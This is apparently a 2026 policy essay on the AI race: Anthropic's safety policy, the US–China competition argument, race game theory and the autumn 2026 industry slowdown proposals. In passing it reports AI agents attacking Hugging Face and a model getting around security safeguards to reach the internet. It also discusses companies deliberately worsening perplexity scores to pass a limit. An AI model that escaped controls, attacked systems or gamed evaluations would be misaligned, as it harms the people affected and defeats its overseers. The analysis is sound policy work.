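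The new policy probably describes more accurately what Anthropic would do under pressure. This accuracy is useful because governments that expected the company to stop on its own might have seen less need to regulate. But an accurate policy does not ensure that the company's conduct is good enough. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a company can be the best available option and still be insufficient. A policy based on comparisons with competitors is poorly suited to detecting that problem.

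Dropping the promise also has a drawback that the substitution argument leaves out. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down as well. There is no sign that any rival slowed down because of Anthropic's promise in 2023, but now that Anthropic has withdrawn the promise once, rivals will be harder to convince a second time. The present commitments are no more secure. Anthropic's board can change them after consulting the trust, and the company does not have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect. A rival that delayed a model because Anthropic was committed to matching the delay might get no warning before that commitment ended.

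## The United States and China: the argument about values

Under its rules on delay, Anthropic compares its safeguards with its competitors'. Amodei's argument that authoritarian states must not build AI first is mostly about what the winners would do with the power. It would hold even if Chinese developers were as careful as anyone in California, and some do take care. Moonshot, for example, made its own model worse at hacking. In Washington, politicians of both parties talk about a race with China, and many give it as a reason to regulate AI lightly.

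### The case for democracies first

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* set out a strategy for democracies. A coalition of them would secure the supply of AI chips, keep the chips from adversaries, and use its lead in AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would then offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a more urgent case that June in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and warned that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). By the end of 2024, a commission that advises Congress had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and in July 2025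 the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan.

The strongest form of the argument is that advanced AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Dictatorships end when they lose wars or when their soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. A government whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's could outfight its enemies, watch its whole population and replace its soldiers with machines. A democracy could abuse the same power, but its courts, elections and free press might prevent this. If China is only months behind, a long American pause could give China a permanent victory.

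This conclusion depends on four claims: being first brings a lasting advantage, China would be much more likely than the United States to abuse it, China is close behind, and racing adds less danger than it removes.

### How long would a lead last?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead big enough for world domination a decisive strategic advantage. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that winning an AI race would bring such a lasting advantage. The race to the Moon had a finish line, but AI systems keep improving, so any country's lead is temporary. To make its lead permanent, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it into lasting submission. Arbel and Tokson think politicians who want this should say so openly.

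They also argue that knowledge about AI leaks quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it was built. But competitors could see that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Companies can also train a model on a rival model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic claims that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

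The gap between American and Chinese models has been small so far. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. In late 2026 the best Chinese models with published weights were still some months behind. Comparisons of public models may understate the gap, because American companies have stronger models they have not released.

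If Chinese companies advance partly by copying American ones, an American slowdown would slow them too, at least until they caught up, so leakage would be negative for a while. With a lead of seven months, the United States could stop for about that long before China overtook it, and for longer if China had depended heavily on copying.

Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, both of which depend on factories and manufacturing know-how that nobody can download. America's advantage in computing power may therefore outlast its advantage in models.

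The best reason to expect a lasting lead in AI itself is that AI may speed up its own development. If it made research ten times faster, a leader four months ahead would have a lead equal to 40 months of research at the old pace. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and limited supplies of hardware and electricity to slow this process. They also point out that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to any network, so even a very capable AI might be unable to disarm them.

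A rival could also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level can resist the most capable state hackers. A thief would still need the computers and skill to run and improve the model.

A decisive advantage therefore seems possible but far from certain. It is most plausible if AI improves itself very quickly, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this is also when its makers are most likely to lose control of it.

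### What would each government do with the power?

The Chinese government would very probably use powerful AI to tighten its control over its own population. It already censors what people read, and it has used mass surveillance against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. It is harder to predict what the government would do with power over the rest of the world.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call the fear of permanent totalitarian rule reasonable, but they point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home. Soldiers and officials who refuse illegal orders are a safeguard in every country, and AI could replace them in the United States as well as in China.

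In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei named the Chinese Communist Party as his greatest concern about AI-enabled tyranny, but he was also concerned about democracies that are competitive in AI and about AI companies themselves.

Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would do what people intend. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

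A country is still less likely to make a tyranny permanent if its voters can remove the government. But voters have to keep that power while someone in the country acquires the means to ignore them. Chinese officials who read about American plans for dominance can also conclude that China must be first. In the race models, this mutual fear counts as enmity, and it leads the front-runner to cut precautions even if its rival has misjudged its intentions.

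### Is China racing?

A country can be close behind in AI without trying to win a race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They find neither the secrecy nor the strict controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors sell AI and benefit if the US government fears falling behind.

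In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander described China's strategy as "fast follow". He wrote that China accepts models a year or two behind while it builds up its own chip industry, and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. This would be a strange plan if the Chinese government expected superintelligence to decide everything.

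This evidence is getting old, and China's leaders may have changed their minds. Trump said he and Xi Jinping discussed superintelligence in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Public evidence also can't rule out a secret programme in either country.

The United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race either. It let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, but by the November summit new American curbs on AI chips were straining relations again, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes. If American officials keep saying there is a race, however, China has more reason to join one, and each side then takes the other's investment as proof that the race already existed.

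### The German bomb

American and British scientists urged their governments to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. Their fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, was working for the German programme. But in 1942 German officials concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and they continued with only modest research on reactors. The German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which American scientists produced in Chicago that December. By the time the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, Germany had largely abandoned its effort to build a bomb.

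In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, who had helped start the British project because he feared a German bomb, left Los Alamos at the end of that year after hearing that the Germans had given up. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience. Work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested the first bomb in July and dropped two bombs on Japan in August, although Japanese nuclear research had never been the reason for the project.

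Nobody in 1941 could have been sure that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, so the decision to start the Manhattan Project is easy to defend. But the project had no rule for stopping if the German threat disappeared. By the time it did, the United States had other reasons to finish, including the war with Japan and rivalry with the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat later recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

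The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. During that time the United States failed to persuade the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, which it had built with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Anyone can test China's models, so the evidence that China is close is much better than it ever was for Germany. Even so, a government that races because of China should say in advance what evidence about China would lead it to slow down.

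### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions that make this race seem worth winning also make it too dangerous to run. If superintelligence would give its owner power over every other country, a rival that is about to lose has a reason to attack first. A system that powerful would also be catastrophic for the winner if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the people in charge could use it to overthrow the democracy that built it.

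Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers into losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of AI. Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side might overestimate its chances in a war. Military AI could also leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where China and the United States could end up fighting even without an AI race.

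They are less sure that either country would attack to prevent the other from winning. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close to being built, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be an extreme step. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

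Aschenbrenner responded to the danger of losing control by arguing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can spend part of its lead on safety. This works only if the leader does slow down, and racing has to lengthen the lead by more than it shortens the time before superintelligence. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and 36 months from superintelligence. By racing, it could extend its lead to 18 months but would reach superintelligence in 12. If it then spent its whole lead on safety, it would have 30 months in all, compared with 48 if it had not raced. Those 30 months might still be more productive, because researchers would spend more of them studying very capable systems.

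An example with made-up numbers combines the four claims. Suppose an American victory has a 10% chance of ending in lasting tyranny and a Chinese victory a 50% chance. If the United States doesn't race, it has a 60% chance of being first, and whoever wins has a 10% chance of losing control. The total risk of tyranny or loss of control is then about 33%. If racing raises the American chance of being first to 80%, it lowers the total risk as long as the chance of losing control stays below about 19%.

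If being first brings lasting power only half the time, the chances of tyranny fall by half, and racing helps only while the chance of losing control stays below 14%. Doubts about any of the claims therefore reduce how much extra danger a race can justify. These limits also rest on the assumption that tyranny and human extinction are equally bad, so they should be lower for anyone who thinks extinction is worse.

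### What safety rules would cost

The United States could adopt many safety measures without giving up its lead. Alexander estimated the effect of state bills that would make the largest companies publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report serious problems. Testing a model that costs at least $25 billion to train might cost $25 million, or about 0.1% as much. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delays would bring the total closer to 1%. He added another 1% for measures that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

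In 2025 the United States had roughly ten times as much computing power for AI as China. Using 2% of it for safety would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, and on that scale the safety measures would shorten the United States' lead by three to six days.

Selling chips to China would shorten America's lead far more than safety testing would. Alexander cites an estimate that allowing the chip sales under discussion in 2025 would have reduced America's advantage in new computing power from between ten and 30 times to about two. In a scenario with more aggressive exports, China had the advantage. On the same scale, a fall from ten times to two would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months. Politicians who oppose safety testing because of China but support chip sales are therefore opposing the policy that would reduce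 the lead less.

The figures are from 2025, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor to change this conclusion. They cover only testing and reporting, not what a company does after a bad result. Anthropic's six-week delay for security in November used up roughly ten times as much of the lead as Alexander's whole list, and a year-long pause might use up the entire lead.

### When does restraint pay?

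Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use simple games to show when a selfish country should hold back. The two countries are in identical positions, and higher numbers mean better outcomes.

| Step in the argument | Neither races | This country races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
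| Winning may not bring a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation and deterrence make restraint more valuable | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The game that represents the case for racing is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

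Making the race more dangerous lowers each country's payoff from 2 to 1 if both race. Each still does better by racing, so warnings about the danger would not be enough to stop them. If the value of winning also falls from 4 to 3, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But racing still leaves a country no worse off if its rival holds back and better off if its rival races, so a country would hold back only if it were certain that its rival would too.

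Once the payoff for mutual restraint rises to 5, restraint is worth more than racing alone, and each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. This is a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who doubts the others will cooperate goes after a hare instead.

With these numbers, a country should hold back if there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact values, and the result is sensitive to them. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5, the chance would have to be above two in three. The increase to 5 also depends partly on benefits of cooperation that the two countries have yet to achieve, so they may still be playing one of the games in which racing is the better choice.

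If a race is so dangerous that letting the rival win would be better, a country should hold back even when its rival races. Arthur Compton at first took this view of the atomic bomb, but few governments would accept the argument.

### The hotline

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese government writes "AI".

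Before the next summit, in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue does not commit either country to slowing AI development. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

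Bessent said after the November summit in Shenzhen that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

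Two countries can share warnings without trusting each other's values. An American official who thinks the worst of the Chinese government would still want to know that a Chinese model had escaped. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevented unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues think countries have the same reason to share methods for keeping AI under control.

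Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have often failed. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate defence line requires 48 hours' notice, which is too long for a fast-moving AI incident. The two governments also have no shared definition of such an incident, and neither can report one it hasn't noticed. OpenAI, for example, did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until the attack was over.

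Regular, narrow talks that both countries find useful have a better record. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend using the two countries' long-running talks on military safety at sea as a model.

### Matching restraint

The two countries would find it much harder to promise to slow down together. A company that stops because it wrongly believes its rivals have stopped may lose customers, but a state fears that the same mistake would let its rival dominate it, perhaps permanently. Suppose the stag hunt's payoff for holding back while the rival races is −5 instead of 0. A country should then hold back only if there is more than a 75% chance that its rival will too, compared with one in three before. Believing that the other side has terrible values is therefore also a reason to demand far more proof that it will hold back.

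Proof that the other country is keeping to an agreement is difficult to get. An American court can enforce a contract between OpenAI and Anthropic, but no court can enforce an agreement between the United States and China. The two companies can also let the same outside researchers into their offices, whereas inspectors checking another country's data centres might learn how to build a better model or find military secrets. Large data centres are fairly easy to find now, but more efficient software may eventually let developers do without them.

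Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed relying on threats instead of trust. The United States and China would each be ready to sabotage any attempt by the other to build superintelligence, so neither would try. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether this would be wise. If data centres became hard to hack or sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, and a false report that the other side was cheating could then start a war.

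Even with perfect inspections, the two countries would have to agree on what counts as equal restraint. If both froze their AI at its present level, China would have to accept an American lead. If they set a limit somewhat above the best American model, China could catch up, and the United States would give up the lead that Amodei wants democracies to have. American export controls make agreement harder, because they are meant to slow China whether or not the United States slows down.

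## The slowdown proposals of autumn 2026

Companies, like states, can disagree about what counts as equal restraint. Between August and early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their most advanced work, and both proposed rules under which all the leading developers would slow down. By December they agreed that the industry was moving too fast, but not on a limit, how to measure it, or who would enforce it.

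### August to December

OpenAI went first. On 18 August, four weeks after disclosing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. A large model is first pretrained, which means it learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, the second stage, it practises tasks such as programming and gets rewards for good results.

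On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. Slowing down would have made little sense to him in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about these dangers from the weak models of the time. He now thought that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

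His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Leaders of three rival laboratories endorsed the essay within nine hours, as Berkowitz recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

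Eight days later, OpenAI paused again, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) explains that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained internet access without permission. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

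OpenAI and Anthropic made their most specific proposals in November. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based on how well a model predicts text. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and outlined a law to slow AI development. Hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed that all frontier developers accept limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December.

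### Short pauses near the front

OpenAI and Anthropic held back on their own three times in less than four months, which seems to go against the keep-pace argument. Competition therefore does not rule out every pause, but these pauses were too short to test the argument properly. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September used up about 5% of the average seven-month gap between American and Chinese models, and Anthropic's six-week pause would use up about 20%.

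If either company paused, the other was best placed to gain, and the two have similar safety grades. Suppose the company that pauses has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe if it is first, and its rival has a 12% risk. If the pause shifts ten percentage points of the chance of being first to the rival, the total risk rises by only 0.2 points. If the pausing company still has a 40% chance of being first, it can offset that increase by using the pause to cut its own risk from 10% to 9.5%. Someone who accepts the keep-pace argument could therefore support all three pauses, and would have to oppose only a pause long enough to let a much more dangerous developer take the lead.

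OpenAI's September pause is also weak evidence of voluntary restraint. Pausing was sensible, but the company may have had little choice, because a model had just escaped its controls.

Anthropic's delay is more informative. Amodei wrote that no specific incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of its model weights. He announced it 11 days after investors bought a stake in the company's growth in its record share sale. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment. The delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells, so the main cost will come later, if a rival starts selling a better model first.

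These episodes don't show how rivals respond when a leading company slows down. OpenAI had resumed training a month before Anthropic's next model was due to start, so the two did not pause together. If either company sped up during the other's pause, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing.

### A two-week speed limit

Anthropic is also trying out a speed limit. Whenever it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

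The wait has little effect at present speeds. If a new generation of models takes six months to build, a 14-day wait adds at most 8% to the cycle. If AI speeds up the work to two months per generation, the same wait adds at most 23%, and at two weeks per generation it could double the time. These are upper limits because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with older models during the wait. A fixed delay matters most when AI greatly speeds up the work, which is the situation Amodei fears.

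This rule treats developers differently according to their position in the race, regardless of how careful they are. A company that is well behind has no models that advance the frontier, so if every company adopted the rule, only those at the front would have to wait. Anthropic also decides for itself whether one of its models advances the frontier.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's first step would reveal differences in how careful AI companies are. A team from an organisation such as METR would work inside a company for as long as the company stays at the frontier. The team would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they are trained. Amodei compares this to banking, where regulators' staff sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees.

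Permanent evaluators could supply the evidence about rivals that conditional promises such as Anthropic's require. If most developers let evaluators in, a refusal would suggest that a company was taking too few precautions, since a careful company would have little reason to hide them.

But voluntary access works best with companies that expect a good report. A careless developer has the most to lose from admitting evaluators, so Amodei wants governments to require access. The comparison with banks also makes the proposal sound stronger than it is. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change what it does, whereas the evaluators in Amodei's plan verify and report, so somebody else would have to stop a company they found unsafe.

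### One number for everyone

Pachocki's measure, perplexity, ignores differences in care. A language model reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the token that actually comes next had a probability of *p*, the model's loss on it is −ln *p*. Researchers average this over text that the model did not see in training:

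**perplexity = e^(average loss)**

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists OpenAI's scores on a sample of its own code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had an average loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7.

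Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of a model's abilities come from a single process, learning to predict data, so a measure of how well it predicts should track progress well. The alternative, measuring computing power, has become a poor guide because developers now get much more out of each operation. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a threshold at that level would have missed them, including some that advanced the frontier.

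OpenAI's figures also show how soon developers could reach a limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. If developers set a limit 0.05 below the loss of today's best model, they would reach it in a little over two years at the old speed and in under four months at the new one. The acceleration may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

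In his reply, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praises loss as a research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets them out. The first is that loss measures only pretraining, so it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of general ability:

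| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was barely better at prediction than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stay near GPT-4's level of prediction, they could have kept the agreement and still built nearly everything OpenAI released in those years.

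Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Test designers usually worry about companies inflating their scores, but a company facing this limit would want to do badly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would catch that trick, but companies could find subtler ones, and some ordinary changes in training methods also alter the score.

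Third, a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some of the recent incidents. The limit could therefore make capable models more dangerous, and a careless company would probably check its environments less thoroughly than a careful one.

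These objections are stronger against using perplexity as the only limit than against using it at all. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that the ability of public-weight models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as that of the best public-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov thinks it is far from certain that the same holds for the leading companies. If it does, a perplexity limit would at best halve the speed of progress, which would still be a larger slowdown than any of the three pauses achieved.

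Larsen and colleagues support the limit on similar grounds, although they can think of better limits. They worry about the discoveries that companies would make but not use while the limit lasted. A company that broke the rules could apply its unused discoveries all at once and catch up quickly, and a rival could steal them. This would be a form of leakage, because careful companies' restraint would help whoever ignored the rules. Larsen and colleagues still think the time gained is probably worth the risk, and suggest limiting research on better training methods too.

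A shared ceiling would also bring developers closer together, because the leader would reach it first and wait while the others caught up. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a tie is the most dangerous position, so raising the ceiling could be very dangerous unless developers had used the wait to make their systems safer.

### Proof before the next step

OpenAI also proposes that moving past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). If each company has to demonstrate this for itself, the limit on each company depends on its own behavior, so a careful company could pass the threshold while a careless one waited.

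This rule would reverse the incentive in the race models, where precautions slow a developer down, because taking them would get a developer permission to continue. The two-developer example shows how much this could reduce the risk. During a joint pause, the careful developer, C, and the reckless one, R, cut their risks of causing a catastrophe to 3% and 15%. If both resume together, the total risk is 7.8%. If examiners instead let C continue and hold R back, so that C has a 95% chance of being first, the total falls to 3.6%.

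The examiners have to judge correctly, though. If they mistook R for the careful developer and held C back, the total risk would be 14.4%, more than the 13% if both race without any agreement. They would have to be right more than about 61% of the time to do better than a rule that releases both developers together. That seems achievable for evaluators working inside the companies, but much harder for anyone relying on published documents.

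OpenAI may not mean the rule to work this way. Pachocki wants developers to stay below each limit until "our ability" to understand and monitor AI reaches a milestone, whereas Kaplan describes the milestone as a test of each laboratory's own ability. If the milestone is collective, one laboratory's breakthrough in monitoring would free every developer from the limit, including those that don't use the breakthrough.

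Amodei would put a similar condition into law. He proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that government agencies or organisations they license would carry out the tests. The law would block a company from training or releasing a model that reached certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. It is clear who would enforce this version, but it gives officials a great deal of power over which company may go ahead, and a government with a favourite company could misuse that power.

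### Democracies first

Amodei's second step applies to companies in democratic countries, whatever their safety record, and leaves the rest for the third step. This fits his worry about what an authoritarian state would do with powerful AI, but where a company is based is a poor guide to how careful it is. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral would take part in the second step, although both scored below the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in the Future of Life Institute's grades.

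The nearest thing to a second step so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor, and have a board committee oversee it all. Every signatory makes the same promises, so a company like xAI, which has further to go, would have to change more than Anthropic. But the accord is voluntary and sets no limit on capabilities or speed.

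Slowing down only in democracies also gives limited extra time. Amodei acknowledges that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if American companies slow by more than their lead. With a lead of about seven months, American companies would gain roughly that much time for safety research, whether they stopped completely or worked at half speed for 14 months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so on these figures his second step can't provide enough time without the third. He wants to keep American export controls on chips, which could lengthen the lead but make an agreement with China harder to reach.

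### Competition law and a missing referee

Rival companies can't simply agree to slow down, because competition law is generally hostile to deals in which competitors restrict output or delay products. Such deals usually hurt customers. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support. Each company could instead adopt the same limit separately, which is how Kaplan interprets Pachocki's proposal. This may be legally safer, but it is less reliable, since any company could drop the limit without breaking an agreement.

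The American government has shown little interest in providing that support. Trump called the White House accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to Lotz, calls for new restrictions are growing, with the balance of power in Washington about to shift. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed.

OpenAI has not settled the most important details of its proposal. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if one didn't. Altman also expects the limits to rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Downes, a Canadian writer on technology and education, concludes that the proposal is "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is fair for now, because a limit without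 a number can't stop anybody. But a limit that developers could raise after real progress on safety would be more useful than one they could never change.

The companies would also need to measure perplexity in the same way. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) explains that each has tested its models on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily create a shared test. It would be harder to agree on what else to measure. Kaplan wants developers to track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover more of the danger, but companies could dispute each of them too.

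In his reply, Kaplan offers to collaborate on shared measures, but he neither joins OpenAI's plan nor rejects it outright. Neither company has yet matched the other's restraint, but Anthropic matched OpenAI's openness in a small way when Kaplan published its loss curve in return for OpenAI's. The exchange took 12 days and gave each company's competitors useful information, which Pachocki acknowledged as a drawback.

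### Who would gain from a limit?

David Sacks, a former Trump official, has accused OpenAI and Anthropic of acting out of self-interest. On the day Amodei published his September essay, Sacks dared the two companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, it would show they were making "another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour.

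A leading company might benefit from a slowdown. If everyone has to stop near today's level, it can keep selling its models without spending billions on the next one. A large company can also afford audits and licences more easily than a new competitor can. The leaders know how their unreleased models score, so they can propose a limit that those models already meet. Berkowitz suggests that companies may also slow down voluntarily to avoid harsher rules, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Amodei himself promises that coordinated pacing would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

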